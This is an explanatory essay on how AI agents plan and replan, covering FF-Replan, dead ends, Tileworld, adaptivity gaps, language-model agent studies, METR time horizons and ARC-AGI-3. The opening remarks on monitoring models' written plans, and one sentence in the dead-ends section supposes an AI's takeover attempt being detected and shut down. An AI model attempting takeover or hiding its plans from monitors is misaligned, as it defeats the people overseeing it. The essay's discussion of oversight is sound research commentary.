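Xu and colleagues take this as some support for monitoring what models write, since a model that can't carry out a long plan internally has to put it into words. The support is weaker if developers train models on short plans and build up to long ones.

Models have less need to look ahead in ordinary text than in a path puzzle. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text and found that by eight tokens ahead, the activations predicted words no better than word frequencies did. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two artificial tasks. In a grammar task, the computation before the first output contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while in a path-finding task it also contained information about later ones.

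### Look-ahead or many rules of thumb?

A network could contain information about future moves without calculating them from the rules. Leela may have learned thousands of tactical patterns, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. To recognise this pattern, the network would need to use the square where the rook gives checkmate. A probe could then find that square, and patching the activations there would change Leela's choice, even though the network had never worked through the moves in order.

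Some of Cruz's results are evidence against the idea that Leela learned a separate rule for each tactic. In puzzles with the same pattern of squares, the component that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth, which suggests that the network reuses one procedure at different distances. But the component matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and other components do similar work in other kinds of puzzle, which looks more like a collection of specialised methods. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

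The evidence of look-ahead is stronger for the Sokoban network than for the chess network Leela, because researchers have identified how the Sokoban network extends a route and abandons a blocked one. Nobody has described Leela's look-ahead in comparable detail. Experiments on language models show at most that some models prepare a word or short phrase in advance, not that they compare several ways to finish a paragraph.

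Cruz proposes testing chess networks on unfamiliar positions or with slightly changed rules. A network that calculates consequences should handle unfamiliar positions better than one that relies on familiar patterns. Ruoss and colleagues' smaller network lost about 500 rating points in Chess960, but that drop doesn't show which part failed, because the network may have looked ahead correctly and then misjudged the unfamiliar positions it reached.

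## When does acting and replanning succeed, and when does it fail?

The Sokoban network can depend on its plans because a push always moves a box by one square. Most actions outside puzzles are less reliable. A robot's gripper may slip, and then the robot's plan no longer fits its situation. The robot could work out beforehand what to do after every possible slip, as Schoppers intended with his universal plans. Or it could plan as if the gripper never slips and make a new plan whenever it does. In 2004 a program that took the second approach won a competition meant for programs that reason about chance.

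### A planner that ignores chance

In the International Probabilistic Planning Competition, programs tried to reach goals using actions with uncertain results. A server simulated each problem and reported the new state after every action. Programs had 15 minutes per problem to make up to 30 attempts. Most entrants modelled a problem as a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of each action's possible results. The winner, FF-Replan, discarded these probabilities before planning.

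Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how the program works:

1. It simplifies the problem by keeping only the most likely result of each action, so that nothing is uncertain any more.
2. It gives the simplified problem to FF, a fast conventional planner, which finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
3. It runs through the plan in simulation and stores each state it expects to pass through, along with the action to take there.
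4. It takes the first action and observes the real result. If the new state is in its table, it takes the stored action. If not, it returns to step 2 and plans from the new state.

Suppose a robot has to build a tower and drops one block in four. FF-Replan plans as if the robot will never drop a block. When a block lands on the table, the program makes a new plan that begins with picking it up again. Ignoring drops in the plan does little harm here, because each drop wastes only a little time.

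Keeping only the most likely result can make a problem look impossible, though. One travel problem had actions that usually failed but eventually worked if repeated. In the simplified problem they never worked, so FF-Replan failed all 30 attempts. Yoon and colleagues later tested a second version, which turns each possible result into a separate action. A drive that may cause a flat tyre becomes two actions, one with a flat and one without, and the planner can use either, as if it could choose the result. This version succeeded in all 30 attempts at the same problem.

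The table shows how often each version reached the goal on 17 of the 20 problems from 2004. Only the first version took part in the competition.

| Problems | Can the program get stuck for good? | Most likely result only | Any possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering boxes (5 problems) | No | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Stacking blocks (9 problems) | No | 210 of 270 | 270 of 270 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
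| Driving with a risk of flat tyres | Yes | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | Yes | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Across all 20 problems, the competing version succeeded in 414 of 600 attempts. The best entrant without hand-written hints or training on the problem types succeeded in 256. Yoon and colleagues credit the speed of FF, which examines only states that look useful for reaching the goal. Planners built on Markov decision processes had usually tried to compute a value or an action for every state, which takes too long on a large problem. Even on the exploding blocks, where ignoring chance is clearly a mistake, none of the other planners succeeded once.

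The second version would also have won in 2006. It succeeded in 77% of attempts on average across nine types of problem, compared with 54% for the official winner. But it often wasted actions. On ordinary block stacking, it used about 73 per successful attempt, while a planner that solved every problem used 37.

Yoon and colleagues think most of the competition problems made chance too easy to handle, so they don't conclude that a planner can safely ignore it. For example, the exploding blocks of 2006 were much less dangerous than those of 2004, and many of the tyre problems didn't need a careful choice of route. On a few that did need one, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky.

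### Dead ends

The exploding blocks and flat tyre problems both have dead ends, situations from which the program can no longer reach its goal. If a block that belongs in the tower explodes, no new plan can complete the tower.

A dead end puts a replanner at a disadvantage only under certain conditions, which Little and Thiébaux (2007) worked out in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* and the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises. The goal must be reachable by more than one route, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. The agent must also be able to make a dead end less likely by choosing one action over another when both could still lead to the goal.

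Replanning fails when a risky action might work and looks like a shorter way to the goal than a safe one. If no choice affects the risk, a planner gains nothing by knowing about it. If an action leads only to a dead end, even FF-Replan avoids it, because no plan that reaches the goal includes that action.

Little and Thiébaux illustrate this with a person stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, and somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Or they can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. (In the version that Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote for a later competition, the story gives the odds as 50-50 but the code uses 40%.)

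Calling for help and using the ladder takes two actions and always succeeds. Climbing down takes one action and succeeds 60% of the time. The first version of FF-Replan keeps only the more likely result of climbing, survival, so both plans look safe and it picks the shorter one. The second version includes the possible fall, but it can plan on the result in which nobody falls, so it also climbs. With either version, the agent dies in 40% of attempts without a chance to replan.

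Another way to simplify the problem is to give each result a score equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total is the one whose intended course of events is most likely. Climbing now scores −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while calling for help and using the ladder scores 0, so the planner calls for help.

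This method still considers only one course of events at a time. Suppose nobody is around to help, but there is a drainpipe. Half the time it takes the person to the ground, and half the time it leaves them on a balcony with stairs down. Both results are safe, but each has a cost of −ln 0.5, about 0.69. Climbing has a cost of 0.51, so the planner chooses to climb. It would have to add the probabilities of the two results to find that the drainpipe always works.

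The tyre problem shows the same mistake on a longer journey. Each drive between towns had a 15% chance of a flat tyre, and a car with a flat and no spare could not continue. The shortest route took nine drives and passed no spares, so a car had a 0.85⁹, or 23%, chance of completing it. Detouring to collect spares could raise this to about 57%. Spares serve no purpose in a plan that assumes no flats, and both versions of FF-Replan arrived in 7 of 30 attempts, which is also 23%.

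An agent can't always rule out reaching a dead end. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) note that such unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited. No policy can then guarantee success, so they look for the one most likely to reach the goal. People can also create dead ends for an AI, for example by detecting its takeover attempt and shutting it down.

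### Imagining what could go wrong

Yoon and colleagues suggest a way to make FF-Replan more careful without planning for every state. The planner tries each available action many times in simulation, lets FF-Replan choose the actions that follow, and compares the average results. This adds one step of look-ahead that takes chance into account. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

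The other is hindsight optimisation. The program generates many possible futures, each with the result of every action fixed in advance, and makes a plan for each. Yoon and colleagues propose taking the action that comes first in the most plans. On the roof, that rule would still wrongly choose to climb. Climbing succeeds in about 60 of 100 futures, and in those it is the shortest plan. The plan is to call for help in only the other 40. Averaging the results of each first action across all the futures avoids the problem, since climbing succeeds in about 60 and calling for help succeeds in all 100.

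### How often should an agent reconsider?

FF-Replan makes a new plan only when an action has an unexpected result. But in a changing world, a plan can become worse while every action in it still works. For example, a courier may be on the way to collect a parcel that somebody else has already picked up, or a better job may have appeared nearby. The courier could check for such changes after every step, but that takes time away from the delivery.

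*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying this trade-off. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world, for example by making the holes disappear sooner. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to decide when to think would depend heavily on the environment.

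*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how long they kept to a plan. A "bold" agent finished its plan before making another, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents could do better because bold ones kept heading for target holes that had disappeared. When planning took longer, the advantage shifted back towards bold agents.

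A simple calculation, which isn't from Kinny and Georgeff, shows why planning time and the rate at which plans become useless both matter. Suppose making a plan takes as long as p moves, and each move brings a small probability q that the current plan becomes useless. An agent that reconsiders every k moves spends an average of p/k moves' worth of time planning per move. When a plan becomes useless, the agent wastes about k/2 moves before it finds out, or an average of qk/2 per move. The total, p/k + qk/2, is smallest when k = √(2p/q).

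If planning takes as long as two moves and the plan has a 1% chance of becoming useless at each move, the agent should reconsider every 20 moves. If that chance rises to 4%, it should reconsider every 10. If planning also takes only a quarter as long, it should reconsider every 5. This assumes that the agent notices changes only when it reconsiders. An agent that can see at a glance that its target hole has disappeared doesn't need a schedule and can replan immediately.

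### Good actions without a plan for every state

An agent that frequently replans needs a way to choose good actions quickly. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when outcomes depend on chance, an agent can choose a nearly optimal action in a time that doesn't depend on the number of states, even if that number is infinite.

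Their algorithm needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly chosen next state and a reward. From the current state, it simulates each of the k available actions C times. It repeats this from every resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards to estimate values. An action's estimated value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the C states that followed it, and a state's value is that of its best action. The agent takes the best action from the current state, then runs the algorithm again from the state it reaches.

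The time needed is at most proportional to (kC)^H. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because the algorithm only has to estimate averages. A poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, and the same is roughly true of C samples of the future. The samples may represent the full range of states that could follow an action very poorly and still give a good estimate of how well things will turn out on average.

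The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with H, the number of steps it looks ahead. With two actions and three samples of each, the number multiplies by six at every step, so looking 10 steps ahead takes about 60 million samples at the last step. Kearns and colleagues show that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

The guarantee also requires far more samples than any computer could draw. H depends on the discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two actions. For a guaranteed result within a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the theorem's formulas give an H of 79 and a C of about 55 billion. The bound on the running time is then roughly 10⁸⁷². The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a vast number of states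 needn't stop an agent from computing good actions as it goes along, though a need to look far ahead may.

A program can use fewer samples if it gives up the guarantee. In the roof example, ten simulated climbs would almost certainly include a fall, since the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If the chance of a fatal fall were 1%, ten simulated climbs would miss it about 90% of the time. Rare dead ends are therefore hard to find by sampling, which can only find those that the simulator includes.

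### How much does adapting gain?

All of these methods let the agent respond to what happens. To find out how much that ability is worth, one can compare the best possible adaptive policy with the best possible fixed plan. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, call the ratio of their expected results, in the problem where it is largest, the adaptivity gap:

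adaptivity gap = the largest value of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I) over all problems I.

In the stochastic knapsack problem, an agent packs items of known value but random size into a knapsack of limited capacity. The agent learns an item's size only by putting it in. If an item doesn't fit, it earns nothing and the packing ends. The same mathematics describes scheduling jobs of uncertain length before a deadline.

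One of their examples, restated as jobs, has a ten-hour working day and three jobs that each pay 1 if finished in time:

- Job A takes 2 hours or 6 hours, with equal probability.
- Job B always takes 8 hours.
- Job C takes 4 hours or 9 hours, with equal probability.

The best fixed order is A, B, C. Job A always finishes, and B also finishes if A takes 2 hours, so the worker finishes 1.5 jobs on average. An adaptive worker also starts with A, but chooses the next job based on how long A took. If A took 2 hours, the worker does B, which fits exactly. If A took 6, there is too little time for B, so the worker tries C and has an even chance of finishing it. The worker now finishes 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 jobs on average. Adapting raises the average by a factor of 7/6, or about 17%.

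Other sets of jobs have larger gaps, but Dean and colleagues proved that the factor is never more than 4. The best fixed order therefore always earns at least a quarter of what a perfect adaptive policy would, even when that policy is too complicated to write down. They also found examples where the factor is close to 1.25. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found examples where it is about 1.37, so the true maximum is between about 1.37 and 4.

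The gap is larger when a failure destroys earlier gains. Barak and Talgam-Cohen describe a drone that collects valuable samples, and each one drains an unpredictable amount of battery. If the battery runs out, the drone loses all its samples. They show that the maximum gap in this version is between 2 and 8.47.

They also measure how much a little adaptation helps. A drone that checks its remaining battery once, and can then choose freely what to do next, can do up to 1.69 times as well as one following the best fixed plan. For some missions, a drone that can check as often as it likes does at least 1.18 times as well as one that can check only once.

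Fixed plans can do arbitrarily worse than adaptive ones when jobs cost money to run. *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) studies jobs that incur this cost whether or not they finish in time. Suppose a job pays 100 and costs 95. Finishing it in time earns 5, while starting it too late loses 95, as much as 19 successful jobs earn. The paper calls this ratio of cost to profit α and shows that the adaptivity gap grows in proportion to it.

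A fixed plan does much better with a small change that lets the worker skip jobs. The worker still follows a list in a set order, but skips any job when the time left is below a minimum set for that job. The best adaptive policy can beat a good list of this kind by at most a constant factor, however large α is. If the worker can stop early but not skip jobs, the gap still grows at least as fast as the cube root of α.

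### Five steps, with and without a second try

The limit of 4 doesn't apply to tasks in which every step has to succeed. Suppose a task has five steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent that follows a fixed plan and tries each step once completes the task with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%.

If an agent notices a failure and retries the step once, the step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.96, and the whole five-step task with probability 0.96⁵, or 82%. This is about 2.5 times the fixed plan's success rate, and the ratio grows with the length of the task. With twenty steps, the fixed plan succeeds about 1% of the time and the agent that retries succeeds 44% of the time.

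Now suppose half of all failures are dead ends. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails without ending the task and the second attempt works. The probability that a step succeeds is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.88, and the agent completes all five steps with probability 0.88⁵, or 53%. Dead ends have removed more than half of the benefit of retrying.

| Share of failures that end the task | Fixed plan | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
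|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| One quarter | 33% | 66% | 74% |
| One half | 33% | 53% | 55% |
| Three quarters | 33% | 42% | 42% |
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When half of all failures are fatal, unlimited retries are barely better than one, because most tasks that fail have already hit a dead end. The agent would gain much more from a safer method for each step. One that works only 75% of the time but never fails fatally would give it a 72% chance of completing the task with one retry per step. The agent would choose the wrong method if it compared the two only by how often they work at the first attempt.

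A fixed plan could also allow for failures by doing every step twice. Where repetition is harmless, as with pressing a lift button, this would work as well as noticing failures and retrying. But an agent sending a payment needs to know whether the first attempt worked before it tries again, because otherwise it might pay twice. The benefit of adapting therefore depends on whether unnecessary repetition does harm and whether the agent can recognise a failure when it happens.

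These figures also assume that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for any other. This is often untrue of retries. If a step failed because the agent had the wrong password, entering it again will fail too. If half of all failures have a cause like this, retrying gives 53%, the same as when half of all failures are dead ends, although here the agent might still succeed by trying something different.

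Steps can also share a cause of failure. In the extreme case, all five steps succeed or fail together depending on one condition, such as whether a network connection works that day. The fixed plan would then succeed 80% of the time instead of 33%, and retrying on the same day would not help.

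## Do language-model agents do better with a plan?

In that calculation, each step had a fixed chance of success regardless of the agent's plan. When the agent is a language model, how it plans can change that chance. Such an agent runs in a loop in which a program called a harness describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model may prepare a few words ahead internally, but the plans discussed here are the ones it writes down.

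### Three designs

Suppose the agent has to book a flight that suits a customer. In the simplest design, it reads the request and a page of search results, writes an action such as "open the first flight", reads the page that opens, and writes another action. It never writes down why it chose a flight or what it will do next.

In the ReAct design (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes some reasoning before every action. For example, it might write that the first flight lands too late for the customer's meeting, open the page for the second, and then reason again after reading it. This is adaptive reaction with a lot of play-time computation.

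A plan-then-execute agent booking a flight starts by listing the steps: check flight times, compare baggage allowances, apply any discounts, and pick the cheapest flight that fits. The same model, or a second one, then carries out the steps in order. If the list can't change, the plan is fixed, and it fails if the chosen flight sells out before the agent pays. Designers can avoid this by having the model write a new list when a step fails or after a set number of steps.

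### How often to plan

In *Learning When to Plan* (2026, first released in 2025), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues tested how often an agent should write a new plan. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two environments described to it in text.

One is a search through a network of numbered points. The agent has to reach a target point but sees only the links near its current position, so it may hit a dead end and have to turn back. The other is Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. The player progresses by unlocking up to 22 achievements.

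The researchers told the model never to plan, to plan before every action, or to plan every two, four, eight or more steps. They ran 100 games for each setting. In both environments, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate interval. The table gives the main Crafter results.

| When the model planned | Reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
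| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gives a modest gain. If the reward is the share of the 22 achievements unlocked, it raises the average from about 7.5 achievements to 8.3 but uses roughly 21 times as many tokens. Planning at every step uses 69 times as many tokens as never planning and gains almost nothing.

In Tileworld, agents that reconsidered too often wasted time. Crafter and the network search pause while the agent plans, so planning there takes no time away from acting. Replanning too often does harm there because the plans contradict each other. An agent might plan to explore the left branch, take one step, write a new plan that favours the right branch, and walk back. The researchers counted how often the agent returned to where it had been two steps before. The agent that planned at every step did this most, but the one that never planned also did it often.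 A plan seems to steady the agent's behaviour only if the agent keeps to it for a while.

Paglieri and colleagues describe the harm from instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans, and Q is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1. The formula is conceptual, and they didn't measure Q. It implies that frequent planning harms a poor planner most, and does no harm of this kind if every plan is perfect.

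Results for other models give less support to the idea that planning at some intermediate interval works best. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network search when it never planned or planned about once, at the start, perhaps because the task was easy enough to do without plans. In Crafter, Gemini did badly when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the markers for a plan with the ones it had learned to use for reasoning. I think the evidence against planning at every step is stronger than the evidence that each task has a best interval, though none of these models is recent.

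### What training and human plans changed

Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide for itself when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then trained it on the game with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained versions that never planned and versions that skipped the imitation stage.

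| Training of the 8B model | Reward if it never plans | Reward if it chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

In the imitation stage, both versions trained on the same actions, but only one also trained on the plans behind them. The plans evidently made the actions easier to learn. Without this stage, the agent performed worse with planning and wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average. With both stages, the 8B model slightly outperformed the 70B model's best result while writing 85% fewer tokens.

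As training went on, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. In a further experiment, the researchers deducted a little reward for each planning token. Agents then planned even less, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the agents had absorbed much of the planning into their parameters. Written plans may therefore help an agent more while it is learning a game than after it has mastered the game.

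Completing Crafter requires collecting a diamond. The trained agent never completed the game on its own, but it did when people wrote its plans, in a demonstration that took about 20 attempts. They gave it a series of short plans, such as looking for iron now that it had coal, then finding a place for a crafting table and furnace. This suggests that poor plans were holding the agent back. It isn't evidence for a plan fixed at the start, because people based the plans partly on what the agent had already collected.

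Other failures were unrelated to the quality of the plan. In one game, the agent had a sound plan to make an item but tried to follow it without checking that it could reach a furnace.

### Carrying out a plan that somebody else wrote

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated execution from planning by giving models the whole plan. In their task, the model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 20 and "grape" is −5, the total after those two words is 15.

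Without written reasoning, most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns than smaller ones before making an error, even though the smaller models had all the knowledge the task required.

Small differences in accuracy matter so much because the probabilities multiply, as they did in the five-step task. If every step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

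H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

H is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes H about ten times as large, but it would barely show up in a test of single steps.

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked how well each model updated the total on turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number, even if the old total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The largest models were almost perfectly accurate when a long history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them worse. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, which may lead them to follow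 a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped.

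Reasoning also let models carry out much more of a plan at once. Given many words in a single turn, the best models without reasoning couldn't reliably add up more than about six. GPT-5, released in 2025, added up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy is constant across steps, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

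These results bear on an older argument about whether language models can plan. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that the models can't plan but can help a conventional planner. Other studies from that time found that models did worse than such planners on standard problems. Sinha and colleagues reply to a related claim from 2025, which took reasoning models' failures on longer puzzles as evidence that they only appear to think. The models followed the right method for many steps before they failed, so they probably knew the plan and made a mistake in carrying it out. The older planning scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models several generations old.

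### When checking helps

The running-total test counts any error as final, but an agent that notices and repairs errors can get through many more steps. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 1%, and the agent detects and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without any, rather than 69.

But an agent that checks its work can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that this happened when researchers asked models to reconsider their answers, and recommends recording spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. Suppose the agent still repairs nine errors in ten but also spoils 1% of its correct steps. The lasting failure rate becomes 0.1% + 0.99%, or 1.09%, and the 50% point drops to about 63 steps, which is worse than if the agent hadn't checked at all.

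The source of the feedback matters a lot. A failed software test is fairly good evidence of an error, but a request to think again gives no evidence about whether the first answer was wrong.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on whole tasks, mostly in software. It counts an attempt as a success even if the agent made mistakes and fixed them. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

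The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the agent's horizon, as a radioactive substance decays by half with each half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

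Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents weren't good at recovering from mistakes.

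Humans didn't fit the model. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. That is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts only 0.4%. (Ord's paper says 6.25%, but this is the prediction for six hours.)

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents too and accepted a new analysis of METR's data that let the failure rate change during a task. In that analysis, the chance of success is 0.5 to the power of x^k, where x is the task's length divided by the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values mean.

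| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes at a constant failure rate, but only about 50 seconds if k is 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the new formula does. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long 99% horizons are, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

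### Does the risk of failure really fall during a task?

A falling curve of this shape doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose the agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 minutes. The agent would complete 28% of 40-minute tasks and 13% of 80-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, an agent that completed 28% of 40-minute tasks would complete only 0.28², or 8%, of 80-minute tasks. The mixed rate is higher because the agent fails almost all of the hard 80-minute tasks, so nearly all of its successes come from the easy ones, which it fails more slowly. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

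Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish the two explanations, however precisely researchers measure them. He proposes using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within a task is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds in one run of a 60-minute task of the same kind. If most of the risk comes at the start, it should succeed in both short runs less often, because it has to get through the start twice.

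METR's data don't support the idea that the risk of failure falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data release, two short runs were less risky than one long run, which suggests that the risk rises during the task. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. Zhao also cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the failure rate were constant, this length would be a quarter of the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding once. In METR's data, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

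Besides a rising risk, another possible explanation is that some tasks are within an agent's ability and others beyond it, for reasons that human working time doesn't capture. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observed that when an AI attempted one of METR's tasks several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent. Zhao thinks experiments that vary the length of the same task are needed to settle the matter.

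This pattern may matter more than the value of k to anyone deciding whether to let an agent retry. Retrying won't help an agent that fails because it lacks some ability. So although METR's horizons include agents' recoveries from errors, they don't so far show how much agents gain from them.

### Present limits of the horizons

METR originally found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures also change when METR revises its method. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon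 of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, but its March 2026 figures were about 55 and 20 minutes.

A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

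The tasks are also easier for agents than much real work. A computer can score all of them, they involve no other agents, and they impose few limits on resources. Even if a 16-hour horizon is correct, it describes success on tasks of this type and doesn't show that the agent could plan a 16-hour project with rivals who respond to what it does.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, doesn't state the goal at the start, unlike most of METR's tasks. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares, and the player has to experiment to learn what the actions do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the abilities tested, which include exploration, building a model of the game, and choosing a goal. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways, so the player must also use what it has learned to plan.

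ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises trial and error. To score each level, the number of actions a human needed is divided by the number the agent took, and the result is squared. Later levels count for more. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. If a human needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores 1% on that level.

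*Schema* (2026) gives the full formula, which weights each level by its number. Suppose a game has three levels and the human takes 10 actions on each. An agent that takes 10 actions on the first level and 20 on the second, then fails the third, scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%. So an agent can get a low score even if it completes most of a game.

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.37%, corrected to 0.50% in April. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores were measured with ARC Prize's standard harness.

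According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's rules as logical statements in a shorthand it invented. Astra adapted to unfamiliar games by planning, since an agent with a model of the rules can work out a sequence of moves in its reasoning instead of trying them on the board.

### What the agent remembers

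With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. Both results come from the same model in the same month, so model improvements don't explain the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary.

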